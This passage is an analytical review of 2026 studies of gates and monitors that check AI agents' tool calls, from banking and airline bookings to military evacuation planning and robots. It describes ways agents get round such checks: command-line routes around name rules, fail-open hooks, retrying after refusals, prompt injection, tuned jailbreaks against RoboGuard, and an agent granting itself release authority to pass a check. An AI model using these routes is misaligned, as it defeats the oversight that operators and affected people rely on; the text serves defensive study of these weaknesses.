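Vendors document how a check should work, but there is less evidence of how well checks work. Two papers from March 2026 show the kind of evidence available.

Uchibeke's bounty contest, in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into forbidden transfers, had five levels. The easiest and hardest levels used the same model and the same authorisation gate, but different policies. The easiest level's policy allowed any recipient and set high limits. Players made 788 attempts at that level, and in 202 of them the model never issued a transfer call. The other 586 attempts produced calls, of which the gate allowed 581 and blocked 5. At the hardest level, the gate blocked every call it received, and no attack succeeded.

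The policy at the hardest level gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero dollars. Any working gate with that policy would refuse every transfer, including honest ones, so the gate's perfect record cannot show that it distinguishes permitted transfers from forbidden ones.

Across all levels, the gate made 4,437 decisions and refused 2,419 calls. It refused 1,453 of these (60%) because the agent lacked the capability it had asked for, which is close to a name check. It refused another 412 because the recipient was not allowed, which it could detect only by checking the call's arguments. A further 173 calls were malformed.

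Uchibeke acknowledges that the comparison is limited because players chose their own levels and did not know the policy, and because all the tests were in banking.

His specification requires the gate to refuse a call when the authorisation service is unavailable. But customers can install the gate through Claude Code's PreToolUse hook, which by default lets a call continue if the hook crashes. A customer could therefore install the gate correctly and still have a system that fails open.

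The other evaluation, *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), covers a layer that intercepts calls from 14 agent frameworks and sends them to a gateway. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, including text in nested structures. It compares that text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks and attempts to read password files, then applies the customer's own policies. The decision depends more on the content of the arguments than on the tool's name. The gateway returns "allow", "block" or "pending", and a pending call waits up to five minutes for a person.

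Yuan and colleagues tested the layer in three ways:

- On 48 attacks that they put together from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, it blocked all 48.
- On 500 harmless calls that resembled ordinary work, it raised 6 false alarms, or 1.2%.
- Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local machine, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

A perfect score on 48 chosen attacks shows that the scanner recognises those attacks and that its parts work together. For example, the scanner found harmful text nested 9 and 20 levels deep, and when text was 50 levels deep, it reached its limit and flagged the call as suspicious. Developers can also rerun such a suite after each change to check whether they have broken anything.

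The scanner's patterns and the 48 test attacks both come from known techniques, so a high score is expected. The test attacks are not a random sample of the attacks that agents face, so the score does not estimate how many the scanner would stop in use. Even with a random sample of 48, a scanner that missed about 6% of all attacks would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.94^48 ≈ 0.05). Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may miss unfamiliar variants and does not cover calls made outside the software it instruments.

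The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Six false alarms in 500 calls is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.6%. All six came from legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack, so the rate would be much higher for an agent that writes such queries all day and might be zero for one that never uses a database. At 1.2%, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls produces about 120 false alarms. If one real attack is also flagged, a reviewer has to find it among them.

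For weapons and locks, the scanner's most important gap is that it looks only for suspicious text. A call to drop a payload at 2610 east, 4385 north contains none, so it passes whether those coordinates are an empty field or a farmhouse. A customer's policy could restrict the coordinates, but the test suite has no attack of this kind.

### Where a tool's name misleads

Both papers test calls that reach the gate and that its rules cover. A rule that depends on the tool's name has other weaknesses, which remain even if the code works perfectly.

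A tool's developer chooses its name, and the code may do more than the name suggests. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`. It writes content to a file, as its description states, but it also sends a record of each call, including the size of the content, to a metrics service that the description never mentions. A gate that permits `write_file` permits both effects. Similarly, a lock tool could also send a supplier data on which cells were occupied.

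Adam and colleagues propose automatically analysing the tool's code to list its effects, such as writing files or using the network. Developers then wrap each effect in a small sandbox that enforces limits for the particular call. The researchers compared this combination with three alternatives by replaying recorded sessions of three scenarios. Each scenario had one version in which the tools did what the user intended and one in which they did not.

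| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six replayed cases are even fewer than 48, and Adam and colleagues call the results preliminary. The drawbacks are easier to judge. Developers have to rewrite their tools, someone needs access to the source code, and a remote server has to prove that it is running the code that was analysed. The analysis is also harder in Python and JavaScript, which many tool developers use, so it would refuse more legitimate calls to tools written in those languages. It covers only the tool's own program, so it could find that a tool sends a message to a lock controller, but not which doors the controller then closes. Covering that step requires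 a check on the command's predicted physical effect.

General-purpose tools cause a different problem, because an agent with a command line that can reach the lock controller can bypass any rule about `set_lock`. Anthropic describes a milder case, in which a hook that matches Claude Code's editing tools does not run when a shell command rewrites the same file. Another type of hook watches the file, but it runs after the change, so it cannot prevent it.

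The usual solution is to remove the general-purpose tool or confine it to a sandbox with no connection to the device. Both make the agent less useful, since people often use an agent for its command line. Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly disable blanket restrictions that get in the way of their work. A controller that accepts only commands signed by the gate, as on the invented base, lets the agent keep its command line, but the base has to manage keys and replace any controller that cannot check a signature.

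Denylists are especially likely to miss new and renamed tools. The previous section's `lock_corridor` was new, but a naming mistake has the same effect. Google warns that the pattern `.*_file`, which seems to cover every file tool, misses `replace_file_content` and `list_dir`. In an example on the same page, the Python version of a privacy hook applies to `view_file`, but the Java version applies to `read_file`, which is not on the page's list of tools. If that list is complete, the Java hook never runs.

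Anthropic's documentation describes several more cases where name matching fails. When a server comes with a plugin, its tools' names include the plugin's name, so a rule written for the plain server name never matches them. A hook for the Bash command line does nothing on a Windows machine where the agent uses PowerShell. Anthropic advises customers to base trust on where a server's definition came from, not on the server's name or the prefix in the tool's name.

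An allowlist turns all these mistakes into refusals, but an organisation that updates its tools weekly then needs someone to review the changes every week. If reviews take too long, staff will be tempted to write a blanket permit like the insurer's.

Some harmful calls use tools that seem harmless. Suppose the agent on the invented base misreads a video and uses `log_note` to write that vehicle T-31 is carrying armed men. An officer reads the note and fires on the vehicle from a console not connected to the agent. The agent has contributed to a strike on the wrong vehicle, even though the gate correctly blocked every unauthorised `payload_release`.

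Adding `log_note` to a denylist would only deprive the officer of information. A better precaution is to check the information before anyone acts on it, for example by requiring a second source and showing the original video beside the agent's summary. This requires time and staff who know how to read the video. It also moves part of the safeguard from the software to the officer's procedures, where no gate can enforce it.

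Another agent may also make the call. Claude Code runs the same configured hooks for *subagents*, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, and passes the hook the identity of the subagent that made the call. This works because both agents use the same harness. A hook in one company's harness has no effect on a second company's agent that has its own connection to the doors. If the first agent can message the second, it can request an action that it isn't allowed to take itself. Uchibeke's specification does not yet define how one agent passes limited permissions to another.

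The gate therefore belongs in front of the device, where it receives calls from every agent. Each call also needs to show on whose behalf it is made. AWS recommends passing both the agent's identity and the original user's through the whole chain of authorisation. This is routine engineering for a single supplier, but on a base with equipment from five, all five have to agree on a common form of identity, and a failure of the shared gate affects all their agents.

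The last weakness is that one name can cover both harmless and harmful uses. `set_lock` both locks and unlocks, and `drone_route` can send the drone to look for a lost soldier or follow a person someone intends to attack.

When two uses of a tool take different arguments, the designer can check the arguments or split the tool in two. Separate `lock_door` and `unlock_door` tools would let a name check permit one and refuse the other, but staff would have more tools to review and the model would have more to choose from. Neither method works when the arguments are the same. A search and a pursuit may use the same list of points and differ only in what someone means to do with the video. A person has to judge which it is, or the base has to do without the tool.

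### How much risk a name check leaves

A simple calculation gives the limit of what a name check can achieve. Let *R* be the expected harm with no gate at all. Let *q* be the share of that harm that comes by routes that do not use the named tool. A perfect name check stops everything that uses the named tool and nothing else, so the harm that remains is

*qR*

If the check is imperfect and stops only a fraction *c* of the harmful calls to the named tool, the remaining harm is

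*R* [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)]

Suppose a less careful base than the one in the example gives its agent a command line and has a single rule, which refuses `payload_release`. Its engineers simulate the agent's work without the rule until they have 1,000 simulated wrongful strikes, then count the strikes by cause. The numbers are invented.

| Route to the wrongful strike | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent calls `payload_release` | 700 |
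| The agent reaches the drone's controller through the command line | 120 |
| The agent calls a release tool added after the staff wrote the rule | 80 |
| An officer fires on the strength of the agent's mistaken report | 60 |
| A second agent with its own access makes the call | 40 |

Here *q* is 300 out of 1,000, or 0.3. The perfect rule prevents 700 strikes and leaves 300. If the rule stopped only 99% of calls to `payload_release`, 307 strikes would remain. Raising that rate from 99% to 100% prevents 7 more strikes, while removing the command line prevents 120.

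This calculation assumes that an agent gives up when the gate refuses a call. Many agents do not. Google sends the reason for a refusal to the model so that it can choose an alternative, which is helpful when the alternative is safe. If a fraction *d* of the blocked attempts end in the same harm by another route, a perfect name check leaves

*R* [*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*]

With *d* at 0.2, the base has 440 wrongful strikes instead of 300. The model could cause this increase without malice, by treating the refusal as an obstacle to the task it was given.

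The share *q* has to measure harm rather than the number of tools. Only one of the ten tools that the invented base's agent has drops a payload, but that tool accounts for most of the harm. The table above counts all strikes equally. If strikes that follow a mistaken report tend to kill more people, that route's share should be higher than 6%.

Engineers at a real base would not know these numbers in advance, and their tests would miss any route they had not thought of. They can at least list the routes they know and mark those that have no check. With that list, the engineers in this example would turn to the command line before spending another week on the rule for `payload_release`.

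## Two simulations: airline bookings and medical evacuation

Researchers have measured gates in two simulations. In one, an AI agent changes airline bookings under a written policy. In the other, an agent plans medical evacuations for a military staff. Neither simulation includes a weapon release, so the figures don't apply to one. The simulations are more useful for showing which kinds of rules a gate can enforce when it checks one call at a time.

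### An airline agent with four gates

Reddy and colleagues used τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. In each of its 50 airline tasks, a second model plays a customer, who may want to cancel a flight or add a bag. The agent has the airline's policy as a document and tools that read and change a reservation database. At the end of each run, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

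The tools do not enforce policy, so `cancel_reservation` may cancel a booking even if the fare rules forbid it. An agent that misapplies the policy gets no error message and may tell the customer that everything is in order, so a supervisor who read the transcript would see a completed task. When the agent was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of its failures were silent in this way.

A gate is useful here because it reads the reservation before the tool changes it. The researchers wrote four gates, one for each of four policy rules. They also checked whether the benchmark's reference solution avoids the calls the gates refused.

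| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals audited | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is not eligible by fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Mispricing free bags, or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
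| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Without gates, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). With gates, it succeeded in 105 (42.0%), a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 21 percentage points. A second round with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the first round's gain is unlikely to be luck. But both rounds used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had tested the gates on no others, so it is unknown how well the gates would work on new tasks.

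Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked a tool call. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change in the other 24 could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts with gates, up from 8% without them.

The measured benefit of the gates depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks picked because this kind of failure was common in them, the same gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12. A demonstration of a gate on a weapon system is therefore hard to judge without knowing who picked the scenarios.

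The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.2, a more capable model. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points and nobody repeated the test. The gates refused calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so GPT-5.2 was still attempting changes that the policy forbids.

In one airline task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Two smaller models handled this correctly in all 16 runs of each setup with the gates, and in at most one without them. The gate reads the booking time from the database, so the customer's claim has no effect on it. Similarly, a message that vehicle T-34 had opened fire would have no effect on a gate at the invented army base, because the gate's rules depend only on the register and the officer's approval.

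### How often a refusal is right

A gate's *precision* is the share of its refusals that are right. The cancellation gate had perfect precision over 161 refusals and was responsible for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. Both are short, deterministic pieces of code that the same people wrote from the same policy document. The baggage gate repeated its mistake consistently, so determinism is no sign that a rule is correct.

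Even a correct refusal may not help the agent complete its task. When the researchers removed five gates one at a time, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Removing the passenger gate raised it slightly, although all nine of that gate's refusals had been correct. In another task, the gate prevented a forbidden change, but the agent kept running into the same refusal, never found a permitted way to help the customer, and failed all five runs.

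A gate with 5% precision is a nuisance for an airline but could be dangerous on a cell door, because a guard who has seen 40 wrong refusals will expect the next one to be wrong too and use the key instead. An operator could not have found the problem from the overall success rate, which rose by 12 points with the baggage gate in place. Each gate therefore has to be audited separately, and for a weapon, someone has to work out the right answer for many simulated calls.

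### When the gate itself breaks

The airline gates fail open, which is tolerable because an airline can usually correct a wrong booking the next day. This choice doesn't affect a gate like the baggage one, which runs without error but returns the wrong result.

The trouble with a weapon is that errors are not spread evenly over calls. Code tends to crash on unusual input, such as an empty field. Suppose the base's sensors have just detected an object and the register has no type for it yet. A gate that reads the type might crash, and if it failed open, the release would go ahead, even though the same gate would correctly refuse a release on a clearly identified ambulance.

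An agent might also find such a gap without looking for it, because each new attempt after a refusal is a slightly different call. If one of those calls crashes a gate that fails open, the call runs. The gate therefore has to handle every possible input without an error, which is hard to achieve.

A gate can also fail open because of how a rule is worded, even if the code never crashes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) distinguish two types of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition is true, and a precondition blocks it until some condition is true. If the relevant fact is missing, the prohibition lets the call through, while the precondition blocks it. For example, when the camera is down, "Refuse the release if a person is within 50 metres" allows the release, while the similar-sounding "permit the release only if the area within 50 metres is confirmed clear" blocks it.

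Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate that fails closed in both cases. It treats "the condition is false" and "the condition could not be checked" as different results, and allows a call only if every relevant part of the rule ran without error. They also proved mathematically that the decision program matches the policy's formal meaning. The proof doesn't cover whether the policy is the right one or the database is accurate.

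They tested the gate on the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench with five models. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and with it they carried out none. Task success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% with a gate that only blocked calls, and 70.9% with one that also returned the broken rule and a hint. In these tests, blocking alone lowered task success by 3.8 points, and explaining the refusal recovered about half of that loss.

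The loss of legitimate work was much greater on a second benchmark, DTap, which tests agents under attack. The gate allowed agents to read records but not change them. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. A base could accept that loss for `payload_release`, which ought to be rare, but hardly for the tools that staff use all day.

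### From a written policy to working rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand. Armed forces and prisons have thousands of pages of written rules and may want a model to translate them into gates. Yu and colleagues tried this with the airline and retail policies. A model read each clause and proposed rules, and ordinary code then checked whether each rule could work at all.

The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%) because of structural defects. For example, the retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have moved past that step. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up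 or calculate.

In a separate test, the researchers switched off all the checks and got 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. A leading commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so using a better model did not remove the need for checking.

A rule can also run without errors but enforce the wrong policy. A telecom policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they should be sent. The rule passed every structural check. The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule over old transcripts, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replaying rules over past exercises would also be a sensible test for a base, though it can't reveal mistakes about situations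 that never arose in those exercises.

The rules that survived cut the share of the agent's airline booking changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. For retail, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so the results don't rely on the gates' own checks. The starting figure for airlines depends on how one reads the policy. It is 36.8% if a customer's single "yes" may cover several announced changes. Yu and colleagues all work for Corners, a company that has published the rules it enforced but not the program that produces or applies them.

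### What a model costs as the checker

The same paper compares a gate that applies fixed rules with a model that reads the conversation and judges each change. The agent did about equally well on the tasks with either one. But runs took 74% longer with the model, averaging 37 seconds instead of 21, and the 250 runs needed 347 extra model calls. The gate took about 3 microseconds per decision. With a smaller model that could run on local machines, the share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate. A military base that doesn't want to send its data to an outside company would probably have to choose between the smaller model and the gate.

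Accuracy may matter more than speed. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, for a second opinion on 159 changes that their handwritten rules had already judged. The two disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the transcript showed that the model was wrong about a plain fact. For instance, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. The rules were wrong in 3 cases, and 1 case remained unresolved.

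The other 43 disagreements were about what the policy means, and more than half of them concerned whether one confirmation covers several changes. Neither side made an error in these cases, because the policy is vague. A rule such as "obtain the duty officer's approval before any release" leaves the same question open, and its author may not have noticed. A bound approval settles the question in advance because it is valid for only one exact call.

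Fixed rules can also block legitimate tasks. Yu and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated workplaces where attackers hide instructions in documents and messages. Their main rule there lets the agent act only on a target that the user named, with an exception in banking for recipients that the account had dealt with before. The rule stopped nearly all attacks, but success on legitimate tasks fell by 5 percentage points in travel, 8 in banking, 22 in office work and 76 in Slack, a messaging service, where it went from 90.5% to 14.3%.

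The difference is where targets come from. People who use a banking agent usually name the person they want to pay. A messaging agent often has to follow a link from a colleague's post, and the rule treats that link the same as one planted by an attacker. An agent that monitors sensors is more like the messaging agent, because it deals all day with vehicles that no officer has mentioned. If the rule applied to the base's cameras, the agent would be nearly useless. On `payload_release`, the rule would block any target the agent found itself, which many people would regard as the purpose of the gate.

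### Four evacuation calls

In each airline example, one call broke one rule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies violations that no single call causes by itself. Its simulated agent supports a military medical operations cell by sorting evacuation requests, choosing landing zones, requesting clearances and managing casualty records. This role is plausible in the near term, but the agent is not in service. An executor carries out the agent's tool calls.

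The agent works under a standing order. Aircraft that fly under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside their medical function. The agent may share a casualty's record only with approved facilities and with authority for that casualty. Urgent casualties must be evacuated within the hour. The agent then makes four calls:

1. It requests the protective marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the forward line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
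3. It amends the aircraft's manifest. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call is permissible by itself, since aircraft may carry ammunition and medical aircraft may cross the line. But an aircraft that carries ammunition under a medical marking loses its medical protection, and continuing to display the emblem is improper use. Intent determines whether this is also perfidy, the war crime of abusing an enemy's trust in such protection. Software can't establish intent, so the simulated monitor refuses the fourth call on the facts alone.

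Refusing an earlier call would be a mistake, because no violation occurs until the crossing. After the third call, the staff could still remove the marking and send the aircraft as an ordinary supply flight, or unload the ammunition and send it as an ambulance.

### Three checks and one verdict

The monitor has three checks, which all read the same record of the agent's calls.

The *spatial* check uses a network of places to test which ones can be reached from which others. Suppose landing zones must be at least 4 kilometres from a threat. A zone with an open path of 3 kilometres to the threat fails, but another only 2.5 kilometres away passes because the only path runs through terrain that shields it. The network also includes computers, linked by the channels they use to share data. If the agent tries to open a channel from the medical network to a partner who isn't allowed to have casualty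 records, the check blocks the call before any records are sent.

The *temporal* check covers order and timing. A launch needs a recent clearance and a recent launch authority, and for an urgent casualty the launch must come within an hour of the report. Authority to share one casualty's record doesn't extend to another's.

The *text* check first looks for an official marking on the record. If it finds one, the result is certain. If not, it searches the free text for words from a fixed list, and a match counts only as a presumption.

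Each check returns one of four verdicts, which run from best to worst: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, violated. The combined verdict is the worst of the three:

*v* = max(*v*<sub>spatial</sub>, *v*<sub>temporal</sub>, *v*<sub>text</sub>)

The operator then chooses how strict the monitor is. By default, it refuses definite violations and passes presumed ones to a person. Under the precautionary setting, it refuses both.

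Taking the worst verdict is not quite enough for the ammunition flight, because the aircraft's location matters even though crossing the line isn't a violation and the spatial check therefore finds none. The researchers therefore let a check also switch a rule on. While the aircraft is on the friendly side, the rule about cargo under a medical marking is inactive and counts as satisfied. Once the aircraft would be across the line, the rule applies, the temporal check finds that the marking was granted and never withdrawn, and the text check finds the ammunition. Such a switch can remove refusals but not add them. The refusal also names the rule and the evidence behind it, which an officer needs to decide whether to object.

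Before a call takes effect, the monitor applies it to a copy of the simulated world and runs the checks on the copy. It then either carries out the call or discards the copy.

### How much the checks stopped

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks, including the ammunition flight, and nine harmless sequences. An attack succeeds if the forbidden outcome occurs, and a harmless sequence counts as a false alarm if the monitor refuses any call in it.

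| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one check | 78% | 0% |
| Two checks, depending on the pair | 33% to 56% | 0% |
| All three, default setting | 11% | 0% |
| All three, precautionary setting | 0% | 0% |
| A gate with no memory of earlier calls | 67% | 33% |

The 11% reflects a single attack, which the default setting sent to a person instead of refusing. The table counts it as a successful attack, although an attentive officer might have stopped it.

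With only nine attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate reaches 30% even when none succeeds. The researchers therefore generated 400 random variations by changing distances, times and the position of harmless calls. The full monitor missed no attacks and raised no false alarms, which lowers the upper limits for both error rates to about 2%. The best pair of checks missed 28% of the attacks. The researchers acknowledge that all the variations came from seven patterns they had designed against their own rules. They also ran a second set of nine attacks, on supply convoys, with identical results, but they had built it as a copy of the first, so it adds little evidence.

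The random variations revealed a bug that the handwritten tests had missed, since people tend to write tests for problems they have already thought of. One part of the monitor looked up permissions by a partner's name and another by the partner's network, so the monitor refused all 33 harmless sequences in which the agent had permission to open a channel.

The text check is the weakest part, because a fixed word list containing "ammunition" would miss a manifest entry like "40 boxes, 5.56 mm". The researchers treat the list as a stand-in for a better classifier, which would probably be a model.

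### What the agent did after a refusal

The next experiment tested whether the mission still succeeds with the monitor running. It used a simple planning program, with no language model, to get urgent casualties and their records to a hospital as fast as possible. The rules on sharing records were not built into the program. Over 400 simulated missions, it broke those rules in 77% without the monitor and in none with it.

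The monitor refused at least one call in 308 missions. In 80.5% of these, the planner found a permitted alternative, typically after two extra tool calls. The planner gave up on the other 60, all of which had no permitted hospital within reach. The delivery rate therefore fell from 100% to 85%.

The researchers describe this as a tradeoff for the guarantee, not a defect, and that's right as far as the software goes. But the rule protects a casualty's data, and a wounded soldier might well prefer a breach of confidentiality to missing the only hospital in range. Whoever wrote the order may have intended an exception for that case or may not have considered it. A person should be able to lift a rule of this kind, unlike the release zone on the invented base.

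A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and planted instructions in its input. The model reached the forbidden outcome in 6 of 12 missions without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. In missions with no planted instructions, the monitor still refused 4.6 calls on average. The model is tiny by current standards and 12 missions are very few, so the test shows little more than that the monitor works on calls written by a language model.

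### Tools without a check and self-granted permission

Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own monitor, and these results may be the most useful for anyone who has to build one.

The rule on where casualty records may go was correct, but the tools for creating records, copying them and writing summaries could each put a record somewhere without triggering it. An agent that could not send a record to a forbidden network could copy it there. It could also open the channel before any record existed and then create the record. The researchers found each of the three gaps in a different way, one of them when a live agent happened to use it. They now run a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with every tool able to place one, and requires a refusal each time.

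The base could use the same kind of test. The staff would use each tool that can cause a door to lock, directly or indirectly, to try to lock a door that the agent may not touch. This test would have revealed the problem with `lock_corridor` before the agent found it. It covers only tools that someone has identified as able to lock doors, so a command line would need separate treatment.

In the second failure, the agent created the evidence of permission that the temporal check relied on. Sharing a record required prior release authority, and the agent had the tool for granting it, so it granted itself that authority and passed the check. The spatial check still blocked the forbidden transfer, though the researchers had not planned for it to do so. They fixed the flaw by recording who granted each permission and ignoring any that the agent had granted. This failure is why the agent on the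 invented base has no access to the key that signs approvals.

### Which rules need memory

The memoryless gate did badly in the evacuation test, but it was a weak baseline. The researchers wrote it themselves, and it checked only whether a record contained casualty data. It blocked every attempt to release, move or delete such a record, even when someone had authorised the action. The researchers did not compare their monitor with a more capable gate that keeps some state.

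Such a gate could have stopped the ammunition flight, because it can check the current state as well as the call. If the register shows that the aircraft has a medical marking and carries ammunition, the gate can refuse the fourth call without a list of the first three. It needs memory only for facts missing from the register. For example, one of the four airline gates, "read before write", has to track whether the agent has read a reservation in this session, because no booking database records that.

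*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives further examples of violations in which every call is legitimate on its own. The rules are that a refund may come only after a policy check, nobody may change a file after a money-laundering check, and an agent may make at most two transfers. A gate that tracks the sequence of calls catches these violations, which a gate that checks only single calls misses. The examples were built to have that result, so they don't show how common such violations are.

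Sankar and colleagues report that their gate stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench. Of these, 411 broke a rule about earlier events, mostly because the agent had not yet identified the customer or read the record. The gate also stopped 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed, and a confirmation is an earlier event too. The categories overlap, but a good share of the refusals clearly depended on memory of earlier events, even in customer service, where the tasks are simple.

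Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort rules into four classes by what a monitor has to know. Applied to the invented base, they look like this:

| What the rule depends on | Example on the base |
|---|---|
| The current call | The agent may operate only doors 11 to 18 |
| Data from earlier in the session | The agent may release only on a vehicle that it has first shown to the officer |
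| Time since earlier events | At most one release in any 30 minutes |
| The meaning of free text | A note in the duty log must describe the video correctly |

The base's gate handles the first class. It could handle the second and third if the drone's controller recorded each release and the approval service recorded what it had shown the officer. A bound approval already works this way, because it carries a record of the officer's earlier decision inside the call. No gate made of fixed code can handle the fourth class.

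A gate can record the whole sequence of calls, so that designers don't have to choose which facts to record. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that lists permitted sequences and allows a call only if it continues one of them. This kind of allowlist would suit a task with a fixed order of steps, such as moving a prisoner between cells, better than a patrol in which the agent must react to unpredictable events.

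A gate can only check earlier events if the log records them. The study of recorded runs applied five general rules, such as "a destructive action needs an earlier approval", to existing logs of agents at work. The rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks in one collection, but also 29% of the harmless runs. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so the approval rule in effect flagged every destructive action.

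The researchers also tried a rule based on where a piece of data, such as the account number for a payment, came from. It worked better until an attacker planted one line in the material the agent read, which defeated a simple version of the rule in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The rule held once it accepted each piece of data only from the specific lookup meant to supply it. The equivalent rule on the base would accept a vehicle's position only from the sensor system, never from the agent's earlier messages, even when the two agree.

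## Robots, excavators and power grids: checking the physical effect

The rules in the airline and evacuation tests depend mostly on records, such as the fare a passenger paid or who granted a permission. A command to a machine can satisfy every such rule and still do harm, because the harm depends on the state of the world when the machine acts. The same command to disconnect a power line may be routine on a mild morning and overload the neighbouring lines that evening. Sending a robot to the end of a corridor is harmless unless someone is lying there.

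A *consequence check* predicts the effect of a command and compares it with a limit before the command runs. The evacuation monitor did this by applying each call to a copy of its simulated world. Engineers have since built such checks for wheeled robots, power grids and excavators, where the effects are physical and the prediction can be wrong.

### From a general rule to a particular room

Researchers had found that the right prompt could make a robot controlled by a language model block an emergency exit or drive into a person. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to stop plans for such actions. An engineer gives it rules in ordinary English. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

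No program can compare a plan directly with "do not harm anyone". RoboGuard therefore translates the rules for the scene the robot is in:

1. The robot keeps a map of the regions it can reach and the objects and people it has found there.
2. A language model reads the rules, the map and a list of the robot's functions. It never receives the user's request, so a malicious prompt cannot reach it directly. It writes a constraint for each rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for what may or must happen over time.
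3. Ordinary software joins the constraints into one formula and converts it into an *automaton*, a diagram of states with a fixed rule for moving between them.
4. The software runs the robot's plan through the automaton one action at a time. If the last state is an accepting one, the robot carries out the plan. If not, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formula.

The joined formula is

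*φ*<sub>safe</sub> = *φ*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *φ*<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ *φ*<sub>n</sub>

where ∧ means "and". If a person is standing in region 2, one of its parts might be

□ ¬ goto(region 2)

which means "at no time go to region 2". A plan to visit region 1 and then region 2 would pass on its first action and fail on its second. With the person in region 1, the same plan would fail immediately.

The researchers tried seven harmful behaviours, such as knocking a shelf onto a bystander, in ten wordings each and three kinds of simulated environment.

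| How they prompted the robot | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Prompt tuned against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Prompt tuned against RoboGuard, with access to its internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. But there were only ten, and they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. This suggests that RoboGuard doesn't obstruct ordinary errands, but it is little evidence about legitimate tasks close to a limit, such as carrying a knife to a kitchen.

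On a real wheeled robot, the tuned prompts always worked without RoboGuard and never worked with it. In one demonstration, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no constraint to apply and let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the approach, which a single check at the start would have allowed.

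### The step that is not hard-coded

The last two steps are fixed code, and Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formula. A language model wrote the formula, so the proof doesn't cover whether the formula is right. Some failures came from missing subtle meanings, such as that a hammer can be a weapon.

The researchers measured how much depends on that step by changing only the model's settings, so the automaton was equally strict in every test. In one set of tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step, 12.8% when it did not, and 25.7% when it did not and its output was also more random.

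A later test by other researchers was much less favourable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached RoboGuard to an agent in a simulated household and gave it 300 unsafe instructions, disguised with five attack methods (*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*). The hazards included fire, electric shock and poisoning. RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the unsafe episodes. The harmful outcome occurred in 24% of them, compared with 48% for the unguarded agent.

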